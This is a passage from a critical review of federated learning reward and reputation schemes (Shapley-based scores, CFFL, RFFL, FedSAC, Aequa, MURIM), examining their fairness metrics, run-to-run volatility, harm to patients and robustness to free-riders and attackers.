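where pⱼ is the share of the update's strength that lies in direction j. An update spread evenly over ten classes scores 2.30, one spread over two classes scores 0.69, and one concentrated on a single class scores 0. The reasoning is that participants with many kinds of examples improve the model more broadly. Because this score distinguishes poorly between participants that have the same classes but different amounts of data, a second version combines it with a cosine score for each class. It gives more weight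 to whichever of the two ranks participants more steadily from round to round, though a steady ranking can still be wrong.

On CIFAR-10 with five participants, the combined score's correlation with each participant's accuracy when training alone was at least 0.95 for four kinds of uneven data and 0.80 for a fifth. On handwriting from 100 writers, it was only 0.40. Even a perfect correlation would leave doubt about the score, because accuracy when training alone ranked C last in the earlier example despite its rare data. A clinic that treats a single rare disease would send a concentrated update and get a low entropy score. Random numbers would tend to spread evenly over the classes and score highly, so the score also violates the null-player axiom.

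| Method | What the server needs | Effect on the axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Recombined updates | Individual updates, test data | All hold, but only for reconstructed models |
| GTG-Shapley | Individual updates, test data | Efficiency and symmetry become approximate |
| Leave-one-out | Individual updates, test data | Efficiency fails |
| Cosine score | Individual updates | None guaranteed |
| Hierarchical method | Individual updates, trusted validation data | Efficiency and symmetry become approximate, additivity fails |
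| Trajectory Shapley value | Individual updates, held-out data for training a reference | Efficiency and additivity fail |
| Entropy score | Individual final-layer updates | None guaranteed |

### The value function decides who earns most

Nearly all these methods judge a model by its accuracy or by something close to it. To test how much this matters, Pejo compared accuracy with the three properties described earlier:

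| Value function | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of test examples that the model classifies correctly |
| Group fairness | 1 minus the difference between two population groups in how often they receive a given prediction |
| Noise tolerance | Share of predictions that stay the same when random noise is added to the input |
| Resistance to attack | Share of correctly classified examples that stay correct when an attacker alters the input |

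The experiments used census records, CIFAR-10 photographs and film reviews, with 4 or 20 participants and with either similar or uneven data. Pejo repeated every experiment five times, with ten rounds in each training run. Pejo left out the first round because the jump from an untrained model would have dominated the scores. For the census records, the fairness score compared men and women. The photographs have no such groups, so Pejo turned 5% of each class grey and treated the grey photographs as a group. The film reviews had no fairness score.

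With GTG-Shapley and 20 participants, the rank correlations between the accuracy score and the other scores were all between -0.1 and 0.1. With 4 participants, the strongest correlation was about -0.39.

These figures are weaker support than they seem for Pejo's conclusion that the scores are largely independent. If each figure is an average over five repeats, unrelated rankings would typically produce correlations of about ±0.26 with 4 participants and ±0.10 with 20 by chance. We would therefore expect these results if the participants' contributions were truly independent, but also if the scores were mostly noise. When 20 participants hold similar data, there is little real difference between them to detect.

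Leave-one-out scores give stronger evidence of a conflict. With 20 participants and unevenly distributed photographs, the correlation between participants' scores for accuracy and for resistance to attack was −0.55, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants that helped accuracy most tended to make the model easier to mislead. This fits how the model changed during training on the photographs. Noise tolerance and resistance to attack both fell from about 0.9 after the first round to between 0.05 and 0.3 later, while accuracy rose, so the participants that advanced the training probably also contributed to the fall. The two scoring methods therefore give different results for the same kind of federation, with leave-one-out scores showing a conflict and the other method showing no relationship.

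To show how this affects payments, Pandl and colleagues divided three collections of chest X-rays among six simulated hospitals, two per collection. They set aside 60 units of money for each of three goals: predictive performance, a small performance gap between the sexes, and a small gap between young and old patients. The average payment per hospital was as follows.

| Goal | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
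|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive performance | 6.98 | 7.05 | 4.96 |
| Small gap between the sexes | 9.80 | 10.11 | 11.28 |
| Small gap between age groups | 4.30 | 6.39 | 13.74 |
| Total | 21.08 | 23.56 | 29.98 |

The third pair earned the least for performance but the most for everything else, and it was paid the most overall. (The paper prints this pair's total as 24.85, but the three payments add up to 29.98.) Its data was the same in every row. Agreeing to "pay by Shapley value" therefore doesn't settle who will be paid most. The members also have to choose the value function and, if they combine several, the weight of each. Once they know roughly what data everyone holds, they can predict who gains from each choice, and the choice becomes a matter for negotiation.

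### Scores that change from run to run

Even with an agreed value function, a participant's score can depend on technical settings unrelated to its data. Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, ran more than 20,000 simulated federations with three or five participants, all honest. They kept the data and the type of model the same and changed only the rule the server used to combine updates. The eight rules they tried included plain averaging, versions of it that adjust the server's step size, and rules designed to limit attackers' influence. They computed Shapley values from recombined updates in each round and converted them into shares of the reward.

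Switching from one rule to another changed some participants' shares by as much as 50% of the total reward. Even the shares under plain averaging differed from those under other rules by up to 30% of the total. In a €1 million contract, a participant could gain or lose €300,000 because of a setting it might never have thought to discuss. No rule was consistently best. The discrepancies were about as large with nearly equal datasets as with very unequal ones, so choosing similar partners does not solve the problem.

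Geimer and colleagues also compared the shares with the sizes of the participants' datasets, which they took as the true contributions. When the sizes were very unequal, even the best rule's largest error for a single participant was roughly 10 to 13 percentage points on three of the four image tasks. When the sizes were nearly equal, dividing the reward equally came closer than any of the calculated scores. Size is a crude standard but a reasonable one here, because the participants' data differed mainly in amount.

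This study measures disagreement between aggregation rules, but scores also change when a run is repeated with the same rule, because training involves random choices. Pandl and colleagues repeated their X-ray experiment 40 times. One hospital's contribution to performance averaged 3.9 points, with a confidence interval for the average of plus or minus 0.45. This implies that a single run typically missed the average by about 1.4 points, more than a third of the score. Part of the variation came from dividing the scans differently each time, which would not happen in a real federation. However, a real federation would normally train only once, so it would have no average to use.

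Averaging scores over several runs is the obvious remedy. *FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) trains the model 30 times, picking one of five aggregation rules at random in each round, and pays each participant according to their average score. The spread between runs was at most a quarter of the spread between the eight separate rules. Part of this improvement comes from leaving out three of the eight, including Krum, which keeps only updates close to the others and had by far the largest errors in the earlier study. Averaging cannot correct a method that is consistently wrong, and the averages were not much more accurate. Their distance from the shares implied by dataset size fell by at most 37%, and in 3 of 36 settings it grew.

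Thirty training runs may be practical for a few organisations with powerful computers, as Geimer and colleagues argue, but not for a federation that barely has the resources for one. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) treats each participant's records as a random sample from a larger population and mathematically derives the average and variance of the resulting Shapley values. A contract could use this variance to decide when two participants' values differ enough to justify different pay.

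A workable payment contract would have to fix the value function, the test data, the aggregation rule, the approximation method and the number of runs before training starts. Otherwise a participant with a disappointing score could reasonably object that it would have earned more under different settings. It would also help to treat scores as equal when they differ by less than the normal variation.

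Even with fixed settings, pay is unpredictable because each participant's score depends on everyone else's data. In another experiment, Pandl and colleagues introduced errors into up to 7.5% of the labels at three of the six hospitals. These hospitals earned less, as intended. But the average payment to one hospital with correct labels rose from about 5.2 to 7.9 units, although its data had not changed.

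## Can better models serve as fair rewards?

A federation that has agreed on a contribution score still has to turn it into a reward. If it has no money to distribute, it can give strong contributors a more accurate model than it gives weak ones. *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Xu, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) adds that this avoids having to put a price on each update.

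Money paid to A is no longer available to B and C, but the server can copy a trained model any number of times, as *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) points out. In the earlier example, the full group's model was worth 20 and the Shapley values of A, B and C were 7, 7 and 6. All three could have the 20-point model. A scheme that rewards participants with model quality might instead give A and B the full model and C a version worth six-sevenths as much, about 17.1, but nobody else would receive the 2.9 points that C loses.

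The efficiency axiom, which requires payments to add up to the group's value, therefore doesn't naturally apply here. The fairness conditions in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (2020), by Sim and colleagues, rely on comparisons between rewards instead. For example, two participants whose data improve every group's model equally should get equally valuable models, and a participant whose data become more useful should get a better model than before.

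### Paying with partial updates

The first such scheme for federated learning was CFFL (Collaborative Fair Federated Learning), which Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2020 with the bank example in mind. The server never sends out the full model. Each round has five steps:

1. Participants train on their own data and send the server their updates, or only the largest entries.
2. The server adds each update to a copy of the model and measures its accuracy on validation data.
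3. It divides each accuracy by the sum of all the accuracies and puts the result, x, into the function sinh(5x), which widens the gaps between participants.
4. It averages this figure with the participant's earlier reputation and removes anyone whose reputation is below a threshold.
5. It sends each participant part of the combined update, starting with the largest entries. The number of entries depends on the participant's reputation and data size, each relative to the highest in the group.

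Suppose hospitals A, B and C, with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records, reach accuracies of 90%, 80% and 40% in step 2. The function turns these into 4.20, 3.28 and 1.10. If their earlier reputations were in the same proportions, A receives all the entries of the combined update, B receives 39% of them and C receives 4%. C has 13% of the total reputation, just above the 11% needed to remain in a group of three.

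Lyu and colleagues tested CFFL on handwritten digits and census records. On the digits with 20 participants, the most successful participant reached 93.25% accuracy, compared with 90.64% when it trained alone. Plain averaging reached a best accuracy of 96.26%, and it was also more accurate in the other five comparisons. The strongest contributor therefore got a worse model than it would have under equal treatment. A bank might accept this if its rivals' models were even worse, but a hospital would have little reason to.

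The cosine gradient Shapley scheme of Xu and colleagues followed in 2021 and needs no validation data. The server gives each participant a cosine score and smooths it over the rounds. As in Xu and Lyu's reputation scheme, RFFL, the smoothed score also sets the participant's weight in the next combined update. The server then sends participant i this share of the entries:

share for i = tanh(β·rᵢ) / largest value of tanh(β·rⱼ) in the group

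Here rᵢ is the smoothed score, and the function tanh rises quickly and then levels off. The setting β, which Xu and colleagues call altruism, is at least 1, and higher values make the shares more equal. The server replaces the smallest entries with zeros, a technique called Top-K sparsification. Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect with five participants, each with 600 images of digits, some deliberately mislabeled.

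| Participant | Wrong labels | Average score | Share of update withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.194 | 34.9% |
| 2 | 40% | 0.088 | 67.6% |
| 3 | 60% | 0.043 | 83.0% |
| 4 | None | 0.331 | 3.5% |
| 5 | None | 0.342 | 1.1% |

Participants with more wrong labels ended up with models further from the server's and with higher training losses. Xu and colleagues also prove that a participant with a higher score will have a training loss no higher than that of a participant with a lower score. The proof applies only late in training, and only if the higher-scoring participant's model is already closer to the server's by a certain margin.

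Their accuracy results are harder to interpret. In one test, ten participants held between one and ten of the digit classes. Average accuracy was 74% under the cosine scheme and 53% under plain averaging. Plain averaging gives everyone the same model, so its average and best accuracy should be equal, but its best was 93%. Both figures are close to those for participants training alone (53% and 92%), so the plain-averaging models had probably been trained further on each participant's own data. Plain averaging did better in a later comparison in *Aequa* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025). With the CIFAR-10 photographs divided evenly among participants, it reached 90.0% accuracy and the cosine scheme reached 61.3%.

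### Smaller versions of one model

*FedSAC* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for such losses. Participants that receive different parts of an update begin the next round with different models, and an update computed from one model may not suit another. FedSAC therefore keeps a single model on the server and gives each participant a part of it, called a submodel.

To build the submodels, the server switches off each neuron in turn and measures how much the model's error on validation data rises. It scales these importance scores to add up to 100. It then gives each participant a reputation proportional to e^(βc), where c is the participant's contribution, and sets the highest reputation to 100. If β is 10 and two participants' contributions are 0.40 and 0.30, their reputations are 100 and 37. The server adds neurons to each submodel, starting with the least important,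 as long as their total importance stays within the participant's reputation. With four neurons of importance 10, 20, 30 and 40, the second participant would get only the first two. Weak contributors receive many neurons, which they help to train, but not the most valuable ones. When participants return their updates, the server averages each parameter over only those whose submodels included it.

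In all 15 of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, the best participant's model was slightly more accurate than under plain averaging. With uneven amounts of CIFAR-10 data, for instance, it reached 48.6%, compared with 48.4% for plain averaging and 34.6% for the cosine scheme. Giving the other participants worse models no longer requires giving the strongest contributor a worse one too.

Wang and colleagues also propose a stricter definition, "bounded collaborative fairness". A participant's final accuracy must be higher than the accuracy it achieves alone, but less than halfway from there to the best model's accuracy. If a hospital reaches 60% alone and the best model reaches 90%, the hospital's final accuracy must be between 60% and 75%. The definition therefore requires withholding more than half of the possible improvement from every participant except the best-rewarded one, which has to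 be exempt because no accuracy could meet both limits.

FedSAC measures each participant's contribution by the accuracy it reaches when training alone. *Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift* (2025) objects that a real federation may not know these accuracies in advance.

Aequa, the method of Tastan and colleagues, uses a "slimmable" network, which can run at several widths. At a quarter of the full width, each layer uses only a quarter of its units. In every training step, participants update both the full network and a version of random width, so the narrower versions are also trained to work on their own. After training, the server has a range of models whose accuracy rises with their width.

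The server then chooses a model for each participant. The participant's gain is the accuracy of that model minus its accuracy when training alone. The server looks for a high average gain with little variation between participants, and no participant may get a model less accurate than the one it could train alone. Suppose three hospitals reach 60%, 70% and 80% accuracy alone, and the full network reaches 90%. The strongest hospital gets the full network and gains 10 points. The others get narrower versions with accuracies of 70% and 80%, so they also gain 10 points.

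This resembles splitting a surplus equally, but the strongest participant usually has the least room to improve, and its gain limits everyone else's. If the strongest hospital already reached 89% alone, all three hospitals would gain about one point, and the weakest would receive a 61% model even though a 90% model existed. The server may even have trouble making a model that bad. In tests where a few participants held most of the data, the quarter-width network was too accurate for the weakest contributors, so Tastan and colleagues lowered the minimum width to a tenth.

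The full network was the most accurate model in 17 of 24 comparisons, and plain averaging was the most accurate in the other seven. With 3,597 writers of handwritten characters, the full network reached 73.1% accuracy against 71.5% for plain averaging, but each round took about 31% longer. Every participant handles the full network during training and could keep a copy. Tastan and colleagues therefore assume that training takes place inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of each participant's hardware. Without one, the server can send narrower networks from the second round onwards, with widths set by a method such as the cosine score.

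### The Pearson test of fairness

All four studies measure fairness with the Pearson correlation, which Lyu and colleagues introduced for this purpose. It compares each participant's accuracy when training alone, xᵢ, with its final accuracy, yᵢ:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all participants. The result is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and −1 if they lie on a falling one. CFFL scored between 0.80 and 1.00, FedSAC at least 0.96, and Aequa between 0.81 and 1.00 in its 24 main comparisons.

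The correlation between contribution and accuracy doesn't depend on how steeply accuracy rises with contribution. Suppose three participants contribute 1, 2 and 10 and receive models with accuracies of 90.1%, 90.2% and 91.0%. Each accuracy is exactly 90 plus a tenth of the contribution, so the correlation is a perfect 1. Yet the third participant contributed ten times as much as the first and got a model only 0.9 percentage points more accurate. Wang and colleagues use a similar example to justify their bounded definition, but they still report the correlation as their fairness score.

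The test's correlation is also undefined for plain averaging if everyone has the same model, because the final accuracies don't vary and the formula divides zero by zero. Researchers get around this by letting participants train a little longer on their own data, or by having them exchange updates with the server one after another. The correlation then depends on small leftover differences between the models. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, plain averaging scored anywhere from −0.50 to 0.60, so the scores are little help in judging how fair it is.

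A more basic problem is that contribution is measured by the accuracy each participant reaches when training alone, which undervalues rare data like C's. A federation that shared nothing would get a perfect score, because every participant's final accuracy would equal its accuracy alone.

FedSAC and Aequa also have an advantage in this test, because their main experiments set rewards by each participant's accuracy when training alone. A high correlation is then useful for confirming that the rewards follow the scores the server was given, but it doesn't show whether those scores are right. Aequa's correlation was at least 0.96 even when participants had equal shares of similar data. The differences in their accuracy were then probably mostly chance, and Aequa still turned them into different rewards.

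### The Waterloo thesis

In *Re-examining Contribution Fairness in Federated Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Costa Campos (2026) investigated what produces the high scores. The thesis rebuilt two frameworks, CFFL and ACGSV (a version of the cosine scheme), and tested them on four standard datasets divided among participants in several ways. Further experiments isolated the effects of the update used to generate rewards, the thinning of that update, and whether participants keep their own local updates.

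Thinning made the models differ in accuracy mainly when the server withheld at least 70% of the update. When it withheld less, participants tended to reach nearly equal accuracy. This makes sense because engineers developed Top-K sparsification to send less data without harming training. For example, if an update has the entries 8, 4, 2 and 1, removing the two smallest leaves 97% of its length. In Xu and colleagues' example, only the participant with 60% wrong labels lost more than 70% of its update. If the same threshold applied there, participant 1 would have lost a third of its update and still received almost the same model as participants with no wrong labels.

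Costa Campos found that much of the measured fairness came from participants keeping their own updates. In CFFL, a participant's new model is its old model plus its own update plus whatever the server sends. A participant with good data therefore gets a better model partly through its own training, and the correlation used to measure fairness includes that improvement as if it were a reward. Keeping these updates accounted for much of the difference between models and much of the agreement with the expected ranking. In the procedure that Xu and colleagues published for the cosine scheme, participants add only what the server sends, so the criticism applies to their results only if their experiments departed from that procedure.

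Costa Campos recommends two other measures. Kendall's tau measures how accurate the ranking is. It is the number of pairs of participants in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. The Gini mean difference measures how far apart the rewards are, using the average gap in final accuracy between two participants. For contributions of 1, 2 and 10, the measures compare as follows.

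| Final accuracies | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau | Gini mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.1%, 90.2%, 91.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.6 points |
| 90.2%, 90.1%, 91.0% | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.6 points |
| 82%, 83%, 91% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6 points |

In the second row, the two weaker participants have swapped places, but the Pearson correlation hardly changes. The third row has the same correlation as the first, but its gaps are ten times as large. The new measures detect both problems, but they don't determine how large a gap a tenfold contribution deserves. Costa Campos also keeps the reference ranking based on the accuracy each participant reaches when training alone, so a participant with rare data would still be expected to come last.

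The thesis did not test FedSAC or Aequa. Its finding about thinning doesn't apply to them, since they give out smaller models instead of partial updates, but its criticism of the Pearson correlation does.

### Harm to patients

The objection in *Fairness in Federated Learning* that poor models harm patients is especially strong here, because copying the best model takes almost no resources. In the Aequa example, the weakest hospital receives a model that is right 70% of the time, although the server has one that is right 90% of the time. The weaker model gives 200 more wrong results per 1,000 patients, and no other patient benefits.

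*Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) sets an even harsher formal condition, requiring that a participant whose data improve no group's model receive a "valueless" model. This is the null-player axiom applied to models. It seems reasonable as a rule for money, but a clinic with too few records to improve any model may be the one whose patients most need outside help. Tastan and colleagues name healthcare among the fields that could benefit from Aequa, but their impact statement doesn't mention the patients of hospitals that receive narrower networks.

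One possible reply is that the federation leaves nobody worse off than they would be alone. Aequa requires this, so even the weakest hospital's patients should gain something. The cosine scheme does not guarantee it, and in many of Tastan and colleagues' tests its participants did worse on average than they would have alone.

Other researchers try to combine rewards with greater equality. *Fair Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Client Contribution Estimation* (Jiang, Roth and colleagues, 2023) argues that medical federations should pursue both contribution fairness and similar performance for all participants, to attract more diverse members. *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that existing schemes let the "rich get richer", which discourages participants with few resources. Its method, for federations that keep receiving new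 data, first estimates contributions and then rewards them in a way that brings participants closer to equality over time. Patients of a weak hospital would have a worse model temporarily instead of permanently, and the harm avoided would depend on how quickly the gap closes.

The cosine scheme has a more direct safeguard: raising β guarantees everyone a minimum share of the update. If the lowest smoothed score is 0.05, Xu and colleagues' formula requires a β of about 11 to guarantee half the update, but they tested values only up to 2. Costa Campos's results suggest that this would protect patients well, because participants that receive half the update end up with nearly the same model as everyone else, but that strong contributors would therefore get almost no reward.

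## Can one reputation score set rewards and remove attackers?

A guaranteed minimum share of the update would also go to free-riders and attackers, so a federation that rewards its members with models needs a way to remove those who contribute nothing. In *Towards Building a Robust and Fair Federated Learning System*, Xu and Lyu (2020) proposed Robust and Fair Federated Learning (RFFL), a scheme that uses one reputation score both to set rewards and to remove participants. They see the two problems as similar because a fair scheme gives little to participants who contribute little, and free-riders and attackers contribute least. Their paper and its 2021 revision, *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, make the strongest case that fairness and robustness go together.

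### One round of RFFL

The reputations of all participants add up to 1. Each round has six steps:

1. Participants train on their own data and send the server their updates.
2. The server adds up the updates, multiplying each by its sender's reputation from the previous round.
3. It calculates the cosine score between each update and this combined update.
4. It sets each new reputation to 0.95 × the old reputation + 0.05 × the cosine score, and rescales the results to add up to 1.
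5. It removes anyone whose reputation is below 1/(3N), where N is the number of participants. This is a third of an equal share.
6. It sends each remaining participant the largest entries of the combined update. The number of entries is proportional to the participant's reputation, and the participant with the highest reputation gets them all.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C start with equal reputations. As in the earlier example with two parameters, A and B send the update (1, 0) and C sends (0, 1), so the combined update is (0.67, 0.33).

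| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old reputation | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Cosine score | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| 0.95 × old + 0.05 × cosine | 0.361 | 0.361 | 0.339 |
| New reputation | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.319 |
| Share of the update received | 100% | 100% | 94% |

C is well above the threshold of 0.111 and receives nearly the whole update. But its lower reputation reduces its weight in the next round, so the next combined update points further away from C's, and C's cosine score falls again. If all three hospitals kept sending the same updates, C's reputation would be 0.21 after ten rounds and 0.13 after 20, and the server would remove C in about round 24, although C had been honest throughout.

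This happens only if the updates are very different. If C's update were at 60 degrees to the others instead of 90, its reputation would settle at about 0.27 and C would stay. In this example, C is eventually removed if the angle is more than about 83 degrees.

Xu and Lyu average over rounds because the cosine score from a single round is noisy and could make an honest participant look bad. Despite the coefficient of 0.95 on past reputation, earlier rounds count for less as the group grows, because the cosine scores aren't scaled to add up to 1 before they enter the average. With ten honest participants who each score 0.5 and two free-riders who score 0, the total before rescaling is 0.95 + 10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1.2, so each free-rider keeps 0.95/1.2, or 79%, of its previous reputation. After five rounds it has less than a third of what it started with. This fits Xu and Lyu's experiments, in which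 the server removed free-riders within about five rounds. With 100 honest participants scoring 0.5, however, anyone who scored 0 would be removed within two rounds, including an honest participant whose first updates were unusual.

### Fairness among honest participants

The 2021 version measures fairness with the same Pearson correlation as CFFL, multiplied by 100. MR and SST are collections of film-review text.

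| Data | Participants | Plain averaging | CFFL | RFFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, equal amounts | 10 | −31.2 | 83.6 | 83.4 |
| Digits, unequal amounts | 10 | 77.3 | 91.8 | 98.3 |
| Digits, different classes | 10 | 64.5 | 81.2 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10, unequal amounts | 10 | 40.6 | 72.6 | 98.8 |
| MR, unequal amounts | 5 | 22.2 | 96.9 | 99.6 |
| SST, unequal amounts | 5 | 64.2 | 93.3 | 65.9 |

RFFL did best in most of these tests, but on SST it was far behind CFFL and hardly better than plain averaging. The SST result may exaggerate RFFL's weakness, because a federation that doesn't improve on training alone automatically gets a high correlation. CFFL's participants averaged 31% accuracy on SST, the same as when they trained alone, while RFFL's averaged 35%.

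RFFL's high scores need similar caution. As in CFFL, participants add what the server sends to their own update, so Costa Campos's objection applies here too, and part of the measured "reward" is the participant's own training. The reward itself may also vary little. If nine of ten participants have equal reputations and the tenth is just above the removal threshold, the tenth still receives 31% of the update's entries. Costa Campos found that in other schemes, withholding entries matters mainly when at least 70% are withheld. If that also holds for RFFL, a participant gets a model almost as good as the full one until the server removes it. The accuracies fit this explanation. On the digits with unequal amounts of data, RFFL's participants averaged 95% and the best reached 96%, although their accuracies had ranged much more widely when they trained alone.

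It is also unclear whether RFFL lowers accuracy. In the 2020 version, with five participants and equal amounts of digit data, the best participant reached 94.8% under RFFL and 96.3% under plain averaging. The 2021 version instead reports 97% for RFFL and 93% for plain averaging. But the fairness scores for these tests are identical in both versions to two decimal places, so the scores and the revised accuracies probably come from different models. The 2021 version also reports that plain averaging with ten participants reached at most 94% without free-riders and 97% with two of them, though free-riders who send noise can't plausibly have improved the model. The claim that RFFL is more accurate than plain averaging therefore has little support.

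### Accuracy under attack

Xu and Lyu also added two dishonest participants to ten honest ones. The 2020 version compares the results with what the honest participants achieved alone, a comparison missing from the attack tests in the 2021 version. These are the average accuracies of the honest participants on digits, with unequal amounts of data:

| Dishonest participants | Plain averaging | RFFL | Training alone |
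|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riders | 97% | 92.1% | 89.6% |
| Attackers who randomise the signs of their updates | 97% | 92.0% | 89.7% |
| Attackers who rescale their updates | 10% | 92.1% | 89.7% |
| Attackers who invert the values in their updates | 10% | 90.1% | 89.7% |

When attackers sent rescaled or inverted updates, plain averaging did no better than guessing among ten digits, while RFFL protected the honest participants. But against inverted updates, those participants gained only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy over training alone. When Xu and Lyu gave everyone equal amounts of data and added two free-riders, the honest participants had almost no reason to join, because they averaged 92.5% accuracy under RFFL and 92.4% alone.

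With free-riders and randomised signs, plain averaging did about five points better than RFFL. Xu and Lyu explain that free-riders do little damage to the model because their noise averages out. Removing them is then mainly a matter of fairness, because it stops them from receiving a model they did not help to train. On these figures, honest participants would get better models by tolerating free-riders, though a bank might still prefer RFFL if the free-riders were its competitors.

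Some free-riders also get past the cosine score. Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* that random noise scores higher as training converges and honest updates shrink, because the server compares each update with an average that includes it. Nakamura (2026), in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, notes earlier findings that RFFL does not stop free-riders who submit the last change in the shared model as their own update. This is unsurprising, because the last change will often point in much the same direction as the next one.

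### Attackers who resemble honest participants

RFFL is worse at detecting attackers who do most of the training properly. Xu and Lyu tested participants who labelled images of the digit 1 as 7 but left the other nine digits alone. With two such attackers and ten honest participants, RFFL did not reliably detect the attackers, because they can earn enough reputation to stay by sending updates that are right about nine digits out of ten.

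Xu and Lyu then raised the number of attackers to 11, a majority. Under plain averaging, the model misread 48.6% of the 1s as 7s. Under RFFL, the honest participants' models misread none, and the best of them reached 93.5% accuracy. Xu and Lyu found this surprising and examined how reputations developed in a smaller group, with five honest participants and two, five or ten attackers. In almost all of the six runs, the honest participants' reputations soon fell below the threshold and only attackers were left. Attackers were a majority in only two of the six runs, so this also happened when they were not.

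The server had expelled the honest participants, so they were training alone and their models were safe. The attackers had taken over the federation and would have received all its rewards, even though the accuracy figures look like those of a successful defence. Multi-Krum, a robust aggregation rule that discards the updates furthest from the others, also prevented the errors in the test with 11 attackers and reached 96.3% accuracy.

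Xu and Lyu acknowledge that such attackers are hard to tell apart from honest participants with small or poor datasets, and they leave the problem to future work. Lowering the threshold would spare more honest participants but let more attackers stay.

Dishonest participants can also get the server to remove honest ones by taking away their reputation. Azz (2024) found that fairly simple attacks are enough to do this, in the master's thesis *Fair and Robust Federated Learning Under Byzantines*. In a federation of competitors, expelling a rival could be the goal of the attack, since a bank that succeeded would keep the shared model and deny it to the rival.

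Azz also developed an attack that damages the model without getting anyone expelled, and found that attacks are easier with few participants. This is a serious weakness in a scheme meant for banks and hospitals, whose federations may have fewer than ten members. Adding robust aggregation to RFFL protected it against the damaging attack. The modified scheme was also more accurate than the original, even without an attack, and still had good fairness scores. This suggests that the reputation score should not be the only defence, but it does not establish that robust aggregation also prevents wrongful expulsion.

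### Permanent removal

An expelled participant sends no more updates, so it cannot show that the server was wrong. Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025) object in *FLARE* that schemes with fixed thresholds can permanently exclude honest participants because of a temporary network problem or unusual data. FLARE has an intermediate category for suspicious participants, who stay in the group with less weight and can regain their reputation. It still excludes those it rates as untrusted.

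Reputation recovers in a similar way in *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025). If a round makes the model worse, the server lowers the reputation of everyone who took part, and later successful rounds raise it again. If the penalty cut reputations by 20% and each good round raised them by 5%, an honest participant who shared a bad round with an attacker would need five good rounds to recover. In *FedTrident* (2026), a scheme for vehicles that classify road conditions, the server adds and subtracts points over many rounds and blacklists a vehicle only when its rating falls below a minimum, so that occasional detection errors don't get an honest vehicle expelled.

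Waiting for more evidence works well when a participant scores badly by chance, but not when the server misjudges it in every round for the same reason. Hospital C's rare patients make its updates unusual each time, so a longer record only reinforces the error. Allowing removed participants to return doesn't help much either if readmission depends on agreement with the group.

A long record can also protect dishonest participants. Nakamura tested a detection method that adds up evidence from all rounds against free-riders who train honestly for two rounds and then stop. No single length of record worked for every kind of free-rider. Nakamura measured success with the F1 score, which is 1 if the method identifies every free-rider and accuses nobody else. On digits divided evenly among participants, the method scored only 0.31 against free-riders who returned the shared model with noise added.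 Using only the current round raised this to 0.93. But on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, discarding the record lowered the score from 0.99 to 0 against free-riders who sent random updates.

Nakamura's own method has the server simulate what copied updates would look like and compare them with the updates participants send. It scored at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings. Because it checks for specific signs of copying, it doesn't treat a low contribution as evidence of cheating. A federation could use a test like this to decide whom to remove, and set rewards using a separate contribution score.

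Reputation schemes can misjudge honest participants. In the tests reported in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, with 14 honest participants and six attackers, the paper's filter rejected about a quarter of honest updates under two backdoor attacks, but less than 1% under an attack that continued throughout training. Another scheme, which used a cosine-based reputation, rejected up to 47% of honest updates. According to the paper, discarded participants may suffer even when the model remains accurate.

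Honest participants still ended with an average reputation of about 0.8 in its scheme, compared with less than 0.1 for attackers. But the simulation gave every honest participant the same chance of rejection in each round, so it can't detect unfairness to those with unusual data. If the filter instead rejected the same three or four hospitals every time, the overall rejection rate would also be about a quarter, but those hospitals would end up with reputations close to the attackers'.

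### MURIM's reported gains

Witt and colleagues still describe measuring reputation in a fair and robust way as an open problem. *MURIM* (Madabushi, Wasif and Cho, 2025), a recent attempt, reports improvements of up to 18% in fairness and up to 85% in robustness. It rewards participants for their contribution, speed and reliability. The contribution score depends on how far an update moves in the direction of the group's update.

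Unlike reputation in RFFL, reliability is mainly meant to detect false reports. The server checks whether a participant's speed matches the computing power it claims to have, and whether the participant has added the agreed amount of noise to its update to protect its data. A hospital with rare patients should pass the speed check as easily as any other. The noise check is riskier for such a hospital. The server can't observe the noise directly, so it looks for contribution scores far outside the normal range, and unusual data could produce such a score even if the hospital reported truthfully.

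To help participants with unusual data, MURIM gives more weight to directions that few participants share when it combines the updates. If A and B send (1, 0) and C sends (0, 1), C can get up to half the total weight. With half the weight on C, the combined update would be (0.5, 0.5), and all three would have a cosine score of 0.71. This removes the disadvantage C has under RFFL. However, an attacker in C's position would get the same extra weight, so the scheme depends on the reliability check to remove attackers first.

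Madabushi and colleagues define fairness as a measurable benefit for participants with poor or underrepresented data. But the measures they list for their experiments are accuracy, participants' net earnings, the success of privacy attacks and the accuracy lost to other attacks. None of their tables reports the benefit to underrepresented participants, so it is unclear what the 18% refers to. The robustness figure can be traced to an attack that inverts and enlarges updates. It lowered MURIM's accuracy by 0.87 percentage points, 85% less than the 5.92 points lost by a version of plain averaging that adds noise for privacy. Ordinary plain averaging lost only 1.29 points, so MURIM's advantage over it was less than half a point.

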